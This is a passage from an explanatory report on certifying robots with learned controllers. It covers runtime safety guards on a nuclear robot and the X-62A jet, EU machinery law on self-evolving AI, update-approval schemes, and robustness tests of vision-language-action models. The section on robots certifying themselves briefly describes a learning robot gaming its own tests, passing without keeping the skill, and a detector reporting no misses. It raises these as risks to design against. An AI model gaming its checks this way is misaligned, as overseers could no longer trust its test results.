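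Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their work. Their guard and planner share a computer and a scanner, so one fault could disable both, although they intend a final version to have separate hardware. The operating system has no safety certificate. The proofs do not account for wrong sensor readings, late messages or faulty motors, and nobody has shown that the planner and the guard together make the whole robot safe. Before practical use, the operators of British nuclear sites or their regulator would also have to accept the proof tools. Benjumea and colleagues concede that a hardware cut-off could do everything the present guard does, but they chose a program because they want to add responses a cut-off cannot provide, such as driving the robot back to the door.

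### Learned controllers in a fighter jet

A guard has already supervised learned controllers in a much faster machine, the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified for testing flight software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, reports in *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that developers working for it first loaded AI controllers into the jet in December 2022. By September 2023, the controllers were flying mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human.

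The aircraft's safety system dates from the 1990s. According to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot on board, who can also disconnect the controller by hand. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told the publication that his team had deliberately left this system unchanged when they handed the aircraft to "completely unproven robots". Every test flight was rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16.

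Because the guard stayed the same, the developers could change everything else quickly. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team sometimes revised flight control software within a day. Conventional approval of each version would have taken far longer.

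In the dogfights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. The safety pilots never used their switch during these fights, according to Kohler. This is a good sign for the controllers, but there were too few flights to establish a failure rate, and the developers had also written safety rules into the AI pilot itself. The DARPA programme manager, quoted in Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), described the purpose as showing that such controllers can be tested safely, which is a weaker claim than that they can fly safely without a guard or a pilot.

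### Taking control gradually

A safety trip takes all control away from the untrusted controller, which usually ends whatever it was doing. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, by Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), describes a guard for the same aircraft that takes over gradually. Its backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. The program repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began this turn now, and finds the smallest margin h that would remain to any limit along the way. It then mixes the two commands:

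command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has nearly full control. At h = 0, λ is 1 and only the backup command is used. The constant β determines how early the change begins. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards forbidden airspace, and the backup command is 20 degrees per second the other way. At λ = 0.5 the aircraft still rolls towards the airspace at 10 degrees per second, but at λ = 0.9 it rolls away at 14 degrees per second.

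In September 2024, the team tested this guard in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot, rather than a neural network, acted as the untrusted controller and tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed above its altitude floor, below its ceiling and out of the forbidden airspace, but the load on the aircraft and pilot exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g.

Singletary and colleagues attribute the overshoot to their simplified model of the aircraft, which treats it as a single point, leaves out wind and assumes that the load follows each command with a simple lag. The guard never commanded more than 4 g, but the real controls responded less simply than the model assumed, so a proof about the model did not quite hold for the aircraft. An overshoot of a fraction of a g does no harm here, and engineers could prevent it by setting the limit slightly lower, but they first have to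 know how large it can become.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes the closest case to a learned controller under this kind of guard, a simulated X-62A flown under a similar filter by a neural network trained by trial and error. In April 2026 the Air Force installed another company's autonomous controller on the real aircraft and, in the same programme, tested rules that keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports these tests but gives no results for the rules.

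### When the assumptions fail

A guard depends on accurate measurements. The X-62A can measure its height, position and load with conventional instruments. The warehouse robot has to measure the distance to a person, and if its sensor reads 10 per cent too high, the guard must act at 2.0 m instead of 1.8 m. If the robot is to stop only for people, the guard needs a learned detector, whose reliability is as hard to show here as on the factory arm. The guarantee is still formally valid, but its main assumption is now that a neural network detects people reliably.

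The fallback must also leave the robot in a safe state. Standing still is usually safe for the warehouse robot, but Benjumea and colleagues point out that their inspection robot might stop next to a hazard. A two-legged robot may fall over when it stops. On the X-62A, the last fallback is a pilot, which a drone does not have. The level turn is not safe indefinitely either, because the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests and the guard had no limit to prevent this. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a planned formation flight in which a guard is meant to prevent collisions, but a safety pilot must still be able to take over at any time. It covers only part of the analysis that an operational system would need.

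Some hazards cannot be written as a limit. A safety program can instantly check an exact figure such as 18,700 feet or 1.8 m, but a hospital robot may hand a patient the wrong medicine without exceeding any limit on speed, force or distance. To prevent that mistake, the safety program would have to determine which medicine is right, which is the controller's job. Benjumea and colleagues therefore recommend their design for places such as nuclear sites, where operators can state the hazards and tightly constrain the work.

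Even a guard with correct assumptions can make the robot useless. In a corridor 2 m wide, a robot that stops whenever someone is within 2.3 m will stop for everyone it meets. A slower robot needs much less room, about 0.6 m at 0.3 m/s according to the formula, so a guard that lowers the speed as people come closer can let the robot keep working. The X-62A tests showed a similar conflict. The guard began to intervene well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor, and when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and guard. A stronger response near the limit would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control.

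Standards for this kind of evidence exist but are less developed than those for conventional software. ASTM F3269, first published in 2017, describes how to bound the behaviour of a complex aircraft function with a runtime guard. Benjumea and colleagues mention IEEE 7009-2024, which sets out principles for the fail-safe design of autonomous systems. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that certification must also accept evidence that monitors collect while the system is running. This evidence would help to reveal wrong assumptions, such as the assumption that people walk no faster than 1.6 m/s, but it would exist only after the system had been approved.

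### Forecasts of danger from camera images

If danger can't be measured as a simple distance, developers can train a monitor to recognise it. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, did this for a small physical car, a simulated racing car and a simulated cart that balances a pole. A controller operates each system directly from images, and the monitor uses the latest images to predict whether the system will be safe a given number of frames later, which for the racing car means being on the track.

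Yes-or-no predictions of safety were not reliable enough to guard a controller. For the racing car, the predictor with the best overall score labelled 18 per cent of unsafe cases as safe when predicting 60 frames ahead, and 36 per cent at 180 frames. Mao and colleagues concluded that predicting the chance of staying safe, with a margin of error, makes more sense.

They obtain the margin by conformal calibration, which uses examples with known outcomes that were not used in training. They group the examples by prediction, so that one group might contain the cases with a predicted chance of being safe of about 90 per cent. They then draw many random samples from the group and, for each sample, calculate the gap between the average prediction and the share of cases that were safe. Suppose they draw 99 samples and sort the gaps from smallest to largest. The gap for one more sample, drawn in the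 same way, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so the chance that it exceeds the 95th of the original gaps is at most 5 per cent. If that 95th gap is 0.06, a prediction of 0.90 becomes a range from 0.84 to 0.96, with 95 per cent confidence. The confidence applies to the average over many similar cases, not to a single moment. As with the runway camera's test images, the old cases must be representative of the new ones.

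On test data, the margins contained the true error in 96 to 99 per cent of cases, against a target of 95, but they are too wide for a safety function. The racing car's average margin was 0.09, so even if its predicted chance of staying safe were 100 per cent, the lower bound would be only 91 per cent. With that margin, a safety program set to require 99.9 per cent would never allow the car to move.

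The results became much worse when the images changed. Some of the monitors generate predictions of future images, which a second network classifies as safe or unsafe. Among ordinary racing images, this network misclassified 0.4 per cent of the unsafe ones as safe. The rate rose to 53 per cent on 500 generated images that differed strongly from its training images. Mao and colleagues reduced that rate to 7 per cent by adjusting the network's weights slightly for each image, so that its outputs were consistent and confident across altered copies of that image. For the cart, the same method lowered the rate only from 22 to 17 per cent. Because the method changes the weights during operation, the network in use is no longer exactly the one the developers tested.

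This remedy is for distorted images, not for new situations such as a track covered in snow. In new situations, Mao and colleagues expect the predictions to become less certain and the margins wider. The calibration does not guarantee this, because it fixes each group's margin in advance using familiar cases. If the network makes a wrong prediction about snow with high confidence, the margin may be narrow. For now, a monitor like this seems best used like the factory's people detector, to slow the robot early, with a distance-based guard as backup.

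### Decisions in an explicit program

The guards described so far can stop, turn or hold back a robot, but they cannot decide what it should do next. The computer scientist Michael Fisher and his co-authors have proposed letting a program that people can read make more of these decisions. Their 2020 certification framework has three layers. The lowest reacts to the surroundings, for example by keeping a car in its lane, and may contain learned components. The middle layer applies rules, such as traffic laws or a site's safety instructions. The top layer contains principles for situations where the rules conflict or do not apply.

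An explicit program of beliefs and plans can then make the decisions above the lowest layer, as in the robot architecture of Luckcuck and colleagues. Safe-ROS contains a very small program of this kind.

Engineers can verify the safety program because it works with a few true-or-false statements instead of an image. Twenty such statements have about a million combinations, which a computer can search. Suppose the inspection robot must return to the door when its battery is low and must never enter an area with high radiation. A model checker would find the case in which the only route to the door leads through such an area. The designers can then decide in advance whether the robot should wait, call an operator or take the route. A guard that enforced only the radiation limit would keep the robot where it was until its battery ran out.

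The program can still act on a network's mistake, as in Luckcuck and colleagues' design, so Fisher and his colleagues also need evidence about the learned components, or a guard below them with its own sensor. Timing also needs separate work. For vehicles driving in convoy, Fisher, Dennis and others combined a proof about the decision program with a second model that included time, and Benjumea and colleagues suggest doing the same for Safe-ROS.

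This proposal requires designers to separate recognition from decision. The controllers that Mao and colleagues tested turn pixels directly into steering commands, with no step in between where a readable program could make the decision. Engineers can add an external guard to such a robot, but they would have to redesign the robot to verify its decisions this way.

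## Robots that go on learning after approval, and European machinery law

Developers can retrain a guarded controller without repeating the proof about its guard. But most of the other evidence behind an approval comes from tests of one set of weights, and it no longer applies once those weights change. A certificate therefore covers only one version of a system. That was tolerable when makers updated a machine's software every few years, but a learned component may receive new weights every month, or even adjust them while the robot works.

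### A January approval and a March update

Suppose an assessor approves a warehouse robot in January. It drives at 1.5 m/s, picks parcels with a learned grasping network and has the distance guard described earlier, which brakes the robot when a person is within about 1.8 m. In March the maker retrains the grasping network so the robot can also pick heavier parcels.

The guard is unchanged, but the extra load makes the robot harder to stop. If its deceleration falls from 3 to 2 m/s², the guard's formula gives a distance of 0.3 + 0.56 + 1.52, or about 2.4 m, so a guard set to 1.8 m brakes too late. The January proof contains no mistake, but the deceleration it assumed is no longer correct.

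| Evidence from January | Status after the March update |
|---|---|
| Tests of the motors, brakes and frame | Valid only for the old range of loads |
| Proof of the guard's stopping distance | The reasoning holds, but the maker must recalculate the distance |
| Tests of the grasping network | Apply to weights no longer in use, so the maker must repeat them all |
| Running time on the robot's computer | The maker must measure it again if the network's size or format has changed |
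| List of hazards | The maker must add new ones, such as a heavy parcel falling on someone |
| Hours of operation without an accident | Apply to the old version, like a driverless fleet's mileage |

Repeating the network's tests is practical. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot drops fewer than 1 parcel in 10,000, the maker needs 30,000 picks without a drop, which one robot can finish in 50 hours at 600 picks an hour. Retesting is much less practical for a learned people detector that serves as the safety function in a busy area, because each new version would need about 180 million error-free approaches. This is a strong reason to keep frequent learning out of safety functions.

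The total can also hide a loss of skill with one kind of object. If glass bottles make up 1 pick in 1,000, the test contains only about 30 of them. If the update has made the robot drop 1 bottle in 20, it would still have a 21 per cent chance of picking all 30 without a drop.

### How a network loses a skill

Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after teaching a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. As it learned the new sums, it lost most of the old ones.

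A network with two weights is enough to show the cause. It calculates the grip force in newtons as

F = w1 + w2·s

where s is 0 for a rigid box and 1 for a soft bag. In January the network has learned only about boxes, which need 10 N, and its weights are w1 = 10 and w2 = 0. Bags need 4 N, but the network would crush them with 10. In March the developers train it on bags alone. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so training lowers them equally until the bags get the right force, at w1 = 7 and w2 = −3. Boxes now get 7 N and slip out of the gripper. The developers cannot notice this from the March training data, which contain no boxes.

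The network had room for both skills, since w1 = 10 and w2 = −6 give the right force for boxes and bags alike. Developers can find these weights by mixing old examples into the new training, a method called replay. Or they can penalise changes to weights that matter for the old skill, as researchers at DeepMind proposed in 2017. Only w1 affects boxes, so the loss for a bag becomes

L = (F − 4)² + λ(w1 − 10)²

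where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This loss reaches zero only at w1 = 10 and w2 = −6.

In a large network, most weights affect many skills, so the penalty on changing them forces a compromise between old and new skills. Replay protects only the skills for which the developers kept examples. Both methods reduce forgetting but can't guarantee to prevent it, so an assessor must still retest the old skills.

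A robot that learns by itself runs a greater risk, because if it works in an aisle that stocks only bags, its training is as one-sided as that of the network in the example. If a hundred robots each learn separately in a different aisle, they become a hundred different versions, and the results for one are weak evidence about the others.

### Machine learning in the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers factory arms and warehouse robots. It excludes motor vehicles, military machines and most aircraft equipment, so it does not apply to driverless cars or the X-62A.

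Makers of most machines may assess them without outside help, but Annex I of the regulation lists exceptions. Products in the six categories in Part A of that annex must be assessed by an independent assessor, which EU law calls a notified body, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms. Two of the six categories concern systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such systems built in. For a built-in system, the compulsory assessment covers only that system.

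The warehouse robot's grasping network performs no safety function, so neither entry covers it. Both would apply to a people detector trained by machine learning that stops the robot, if the detector's behaviour counts as self-evolving.

The maker can choose between three forms of independent assessment. In type-examination, the notified body examines the design and a specimen. This suits identical products, but robots that learn separately stop matching the specimen. In unit verification, the notified body examines each machine, but only as it is on the day of the examination. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and audits the maker's system for designing, building and testing its products. This probably suits frequent updates best, because the auditors can examine how the maker handles changes. However, like all process evidence, it cannot rule out that a careful maker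 will release a bad network.

### Limits on what a machine may learn

The regulation allows a machine to keep learning after sale, but prohibits the machine or its operator from changing its settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. The maker's risk assessment must set the limits of the safety functions and cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

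Engineers can keep a robot within its permitted movement space by using a guard that the network cannot alter. It is much harder to show that nothing the network learns could lead to a hazard, because nobody can identify the danger by inspecting the network's weights. The practical solution is to store every safety limit outside the learned component. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet one of the regulation's objectives, the manufacturer must come as close as possible, and somebody must then judge whether the result is acceptable.

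Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must also communicate to operators "what it is going to do and why". A program with explicit beliefs and plans, like the one in the nuclear inspection robot, can do this accurately, but the tests of driving models suggested that a network's written reasoning may not accurately explain its actions.

Makers must enable two kinds of record. The first is a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, which must stay enabled for five years after each upload. An investigator could use it to establish which weights a people detector was running on a given date. The second is required for machines with self-evolving behaviour and contains data on the decisions of software-based safety systems. The maker must ensure that this data is kept for one year.

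The regulation does not specify which data are enough for the decision record. A detector that saves an image only when it finds a person will save nothing when it misses one, which is the case an investigator most needs. Continuous video would capture these misses, but at 4 megabits a second one camera produces about 16 terabytes a year. Both kinds of record are kept only to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine conforms, so these provisions give an injured worker no right to them.

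### Substantial modification

Anyone who carries out a "substantial modification" of a machine takes on the duties of its manufacturer and must have it assessed again under the applicable procedure. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. A change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. That hazard or risk must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

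Suppose the warehouse's owner retrains the robot for heavier parcels without consulting the maker. If the robot now needs ballast to keep it from tipping over, the owner has probably become its manufacturer. If the only change needed is to increase the guard's distance from 1.8 to 2.4 m, the definition may not apply, because nobody is adding a protective device, even though forgetting the adjustment could injure someone. The definition may also not cover a retrained people detector that misses more people, if the remedy is more training.

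When the maker issues the update, the word "planned" is hard to apply. The maker had obviously planned the March update by March, but it may not have done so when it sold the robot in January, and the definition of substantial modification does not specify which date matters. A robot that retrains itself fits the definition even less well, because the regulation refers to a natural or legal person who carries out the modification. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, which is drafting the official guide to the regulation, reported two meetings on substantial modification and "slow progress" in its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026).

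### Whether a frozen network is self-evolving

Most learned components have fixed weights when the maker sells them. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the Part A entries cover these fixed-weight components.

On the narrow reading, a machine's behaviour evolves only if it keeps learning after sale. This is the more natural meaning. It also fits the passages on a machine's "learning phase" and on hazards that arise from its intended evolution during its life, since a network that has stopped learning doesn't evolve.

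The testing company Intertek argues in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* (2025) for a broad reading of "self-evolving", based on what a system can do. It accepts that most deployed models are static, but says they may still count as self-evolving if training has taught them to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells assessments, so it would gain business from this reading. Its test is also too loose, because even a thermostat responds to new inputs.

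A better argument for the wide reading is that an outside assessor is useful because nobody can check a network by reading it, whether the network is frozen or still learning. The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed all software that ensures safety functions, "including AI systems", and the legislators replaced this with the present wording. They evidently meant to leave some AI out, but perhaps only programs with hand-written rules, so the drafting history gives limited help. The wide reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, although the wording seems to favour the narrow one.

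The dispute matters less for a people detector sold as a separate product. Part B of Annex I lists protective devices that detect the presence of persons, whether or not they learn. Makers may assess these devices themselves, without a notified body, only if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially recognised as a way to comply with a law. None under the Machinery Regulation deals with AI yet, so the maker of a detector built with machine learning would probably need a notified body on either reading.

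Who may assess a detector that the robot's maker builds in depends on how the dispute is resolved. Warehouse robots are not in Annex I, so on the narrow reading the maker alone could assess a frozen built-in detector. Different rules could then apply to two robots with the same network because one maker bought the detector and the other developed it.

### Guidance, standards and assessors

The Commission has published no guidance that settles the question. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group reported a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical publisher, reports that the AI content of the original proposal came from fewer than six of the 28 countries on the Commission's expert group, which may help explain why so many disagreements remain.

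According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group approved four draft chapters, including one on the version log, on 5 November 2026. The draft on AI safety functions still lacked full approval from the editors. The complete guide is due by the end of 2026 and will not be legally binding. Makers may therefore have only a few weeks, or no time, to read the guidance on AI before the regulation applies.

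EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* reported at the end of July 2026 that harmonised standards on AI were not yet available under the regulation, although its safety requirements apply in full. The technical specification meant to replace TR 5469 is also unfinished.

The rules for appointing notified bodies have applied since January 2024, and the Commission lists appointed bodies in a public database. A maker needs a body whose appointment covers the entries on self-evolving behaviour. Appointment authorises the body to do the work but doesn't mean it has an agreed method. Without a standard, each body must decide for itself how many failures to detect a person are too many, and two bodies could reasonably disagree.

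### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains separate requirements for "high-risk" AI, so makers of some robots would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. Only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

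The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. They must also cover quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. From January 2027 until the new requirements take effect, makers follow the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, makers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that their high-risk systems comply.

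AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the machine itself, and the machine belongs to a category that requires outside assessment. Safety components include any part whose failure endangers people. A machine in such a category counts even if its maker can avoid outside assessment by following standards. In an analysis attached to the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), the UK government says that products outside Annex I therefore cannot be high-risk. It expects relatively few machines to qualify at present.

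This makes the dispute over frozen networks more important. If a frozen built-in people detector is not self-evolving, the robot's maker does not need a notified body in 2027 or have to meet the new AI requirements in 2028. Yet the robot could injure people in the same way as one whose detector falls under both sets of rules.

### Freezing and recertifying

The simplest way to handle changes to a robot's model is to forbid them between approvals. The maker freezes the weights, the assessor tests that version, and any new version goes back to the assessor. Everyone knows which version is approved, and investigators can rerun its decisions after an accident.

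The weakness is that people can be injured while a repair awaits approval. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots works day and night with a known fault that injures one person per million robot-hours. If the assessor takes four months to approve the repair, the fleet works another 2.9 million robot-hours, and about three more people are hurt. The maker could stop the fleet instead, but a company that expects a long and costly assessment has a reason to describe the fault as minor.

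The law can add to this temptation. Under the AI Act, a maker whose high-risk product is already on sale when the new rules start to apply can keep selling it without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. The exemption ends even if the change makes the product safer.

### A plan of changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried to reduce the delay for medical devices. Since December 2022, US law has allowed it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The maker can then release the changes in the plan without a new application. In guidance from 2024, the FDA asks makers to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

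For the warehouse robot, a plan might allow the maker to retrain the grasping network for new parcels up to 10 kg, with no change to speed or braking. Before being installed on the robots, every new version would have to pass the January tests again, with at least 30,000 error-free picks for each type of parcel. If the March update included parcels over 10 kg, it would need a fresh assessment, including a new check of the guard's distance.

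This seems the best available method for learned components outside the safety function, because the assessor sets the boundaries and the maker can still repair faults quickly. It works only for changes that somebody foresaw, and it is only as good as the tests in the plan. Waymo's own approval process, for example, did not stop the release that caused its cars to pass school buses.

Small losses can also add up. If each version is allowed to do 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, twenty updates can lead to a 2-point drop, so the plan should compare every version with the January results. The maker also needs new test examples from time to time, for the same reason the runway camera's developers kept a separate test set.

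European law can accommodate such plans. Under the AI Act, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment are not substantial modifications, even if the system keeps learning. The Omnibus does not require the Commission to carry this provision over to machinery. However, the Machinery Regulation's own definition of substantial modification excludes changes that the maker foresaw or planned, which may have much the same effect. A maker who wants to rely on this exclusion should write the plan before selling the first robot.

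### Approval that widens or narrows with use

Under dynamic certification, an authority approves particular uses in particular places and revises the list as evidence comes in. Engineers start with models and laboratory tests, then try the robot under close supervision in deliberately difficult conditions. After that, the robot works normally while somebody monitors it. If results are bad at any stage, the robot may go back to an earlier one. Proponents compare this with how regulators allow a new drug first for a few patients and later for many.

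Suppose the warehouse robot has met people 30,000 times under supervision without hurting anyone. Its maker can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it injures someone in fewer than 1 encounter in 10,000. That means at most about one injury in 100,000 hours at night, when the robot meets one person every ten hours, but up to about one in 170 hours during the day, when it has 60 encounters an hour. An authority could therefore approve the robot for the night shift and wait for more evidence before allowing it to work by day. This assumes that people behave the same way on both shifts, which supervised trials would have to check.

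The main advantage is that a hidden fault shows up while few people are exposed to it. But those people bear a risk of unknown size, and they may not have agreed to it. The authority also needs staff and reliable data for as long as the robot is in use. Companies will always press to widen an approval and will lose money if it is narrowed, so the conditions for narrowing it should be in writing from the start.

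Learning also weakens the evidence. If the robot gets new weights in March, its 30,000 earlier encounters are evidence about the old version. Dynamic certification therefore works better for changes in where a robot is used than for changes in the robot itself, unless the authority combines it with a plan for updates.

### Robots that certify themselves

A robot that learns on its own could run a set of tests after each round of learning and keep the new weights only if it passed. Such automatic tests would be faster than any assessor and are a sensible part of a change plan.

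Tests become unreliable when the robot supplies its own evidence. A people detector asked to count the people it has missed will always report zero. A separate laser scanner could record every object that came close, so that a person could check for any the detector had missed. The test program must also be fixed, and the learning system must have no way to change it or the pass mark. Otherwise a robot might learn to pass the test without keeping the skill, which would be a milder form of the behavior of Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's robot, which reacts to its examination.

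An assessor independent of the robot therefore has to approve the testing program and check it from time to time, preferably with examples that neither the robot nor its developers have had access to. The assessor then examines the testing program instead of the network, which is larger and changes more often. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the machine's compliance by drawing up a declaration of conformity, and remains responsible even if the robot passes its own test.

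## Humanoid robots directed by vision-language-action models

The warehouse robot only picks parcels, however often its maker retrains it, whereas makers of humanoids, robots with roughly the shape and size of a person, want a machine that does whatever somebody asks. Many makers direct their humanoids with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. Researchers have mostly tested VLAs on single robot arms, many of them simulated, so the results concern this way of making decisions rather than any particular humanoid.

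### From a sentence to a joint movement

Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the web. They then train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot performing a task, often with a person steering it. *Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning* (Arriaga, Adam and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes of two such models. OpenVLA has 7 billion weights and learned from 970,000 demonstrations, while RT-2-X has 55 billion and learned from more than a million. OpenVLA has about half a million times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network.

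When the robot runs, the program cuts each camera image into small patches and turns every patch, and every word of the instruction, into a list of numbers. The network's layers combine these lists, so the word "cup" can change how much the patches showing a cup affect the result. The last layers produce an action. In the experiments in *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an action consists of seven numbers. Three give the target position of the robot's hand, three give its tilt, and one opens or closes the gripper. Conventional software then works out the joint angles that put the hand there and drives the motors. The cameras take new images and the cycle repeats. In the tests on a real arm, the cycle ran twice a second for up to 400 steps, or 1,000 for long tasks. A humanoid needs more numbers, for two arms and often for the fingers and waist, and usually a separate, faster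 controller to keep it upright.

Many of these models output a probability distribution over actions, and the program draws one action from it at random. Suppose half the people who recorded the demonstrations reached around a vase on the left and half on the right. A network trained to output the average action would send the hand straight into the vase. If the network instead outputs a distribution, it can give both routes a high probability and the middle a low one, and the random draw determines which route the hand takes.

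Two runs from the same starting image can therefore differ. If the hand goes left in one run and right in the other, all later images differ too. Developers can make the model deterministic by fixing the random numbers or always taking the most probable action, but this makes it no more predictable in a real kitchen. If they keep the randomness and each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing a bad action, a run of 400 steps has a 33 per cent chance of drawing at least one. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test suite, recommends running each task several times for this reason.

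### The hazards of clearing a table

A robot that accepts 20 verbs, 200 objects and 50 places can receive 200,000 different instructions of the form "put the cup on the shelf". No assessor will test them all, and people will also combine them. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction. Success on single instructions is therefore weak evidence that a robot can carry out combinations of them.

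Carrying out even one short instruction can involve more hazards than anyone can list. Suppose someone tells the robot to clear the table after a family dinner. The table has plates, a hot pan, a carving knife and a wallet on it, and a two-year-old is reaching for the last potato.

The robot can carry the hot pan at the speed, height and grip force that would be right for a cold one. It does harm only if it puts the pan on a plastic tray or within the child's reach. An ordinary camera doesn't measure temperature. The designers could add a heat sensor and forbid the robot to put anything above 60 °C on plastic. A runtime guard could then check the temperature, but it would still have to recognise plastic.

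A limit on force gives little protection when the robot is holding a knife. A push of 10 N spread over 1 cm² of skin produces a pressure of 0.1 megapascals. The same push through 1 cm of blade with an edge 0.01 mm thick produces 100 megapascals, a thousand times as much. The safe force therefore depends on what the robot is holding and which way the object points.

A distance limit would protect the child's hand, but the guard used on the warehouse robot would stop this robot about 1.8 m from the child, and the table would never get cleared. To work beside the child, the robot has to distinguish a hand resting on a plate from the plate. Throwing the wallet away with the napkins would also be a mistake, but it involves no dangerous speed, force, distance or temperature.

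Engineers can turn each of these hazards into a requirement once they have thought of it, but people will create others that engineers did not anticipate, such as by leaving pills beside a glass or a candle under a paper lampshade. Chen and colleagues drew up 51 risky scenarios in seven categories, including fire, food, privacy and injury, based partly on ISO 13482, the safety standard for service robots. The list is a useful basis for tests, but it is far too short to cover the hazards of a robot that takes any instruction.

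### Success when the camera moves

The most widely used test of VLAs is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. Many models now succeed in more than 95 per cent of attempts. Zhou and colleagues object that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to notice. A model can therefore score well by repeating movements it has memorised.

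*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models by changing one condition at a time: the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting or background, the image quality, or the arrangement of objects. According to *DIVA* (2026), the test contains 10,030 altered tasks, including 1,599 with a changed camera view. The arm tries each task once, and the models train only on the unaltered version. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports results for a newer model on the same test.

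| Success rate (%) | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered tasks | 94.2 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| Camera moved | 15.8 | 59.7 | 60.9 |
| Different starting pose | 6.6 | 37.2 | 96.2 |
| Instruction reworded | 61.0 | 81.5 | 91.2 |
| Lighting changed | 79.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| Objects rearranged | 70.4 | 77.1 | 58.4 |

Models have improved since 2025, but unevenly. ΔWAM handles a new starting pose almost perfectly, yet does worse than the two older models when the objects are in new places. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeds in 82.1 per cent of the rearranged tasks but only 66.0 per cent of those with a new starting pose. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes another whose success rate falls by only 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changes, but drops to 9.8 per cent when the camera moves. An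 assessor therefore cannot infer from a model's performance under one kind of change how it will perform under another, and in a kitchen several things change at once.

The fairly good scores for reworded instructions are partly misleading. Fei and colleagues also gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and on one group of tasks its success rate hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, because the models tended to fetch what they had fetched in training. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency when the instructions were strings of random letters. When they removed the salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood. A robot that behaves like this may ignore an instruction such as "leave the knife".

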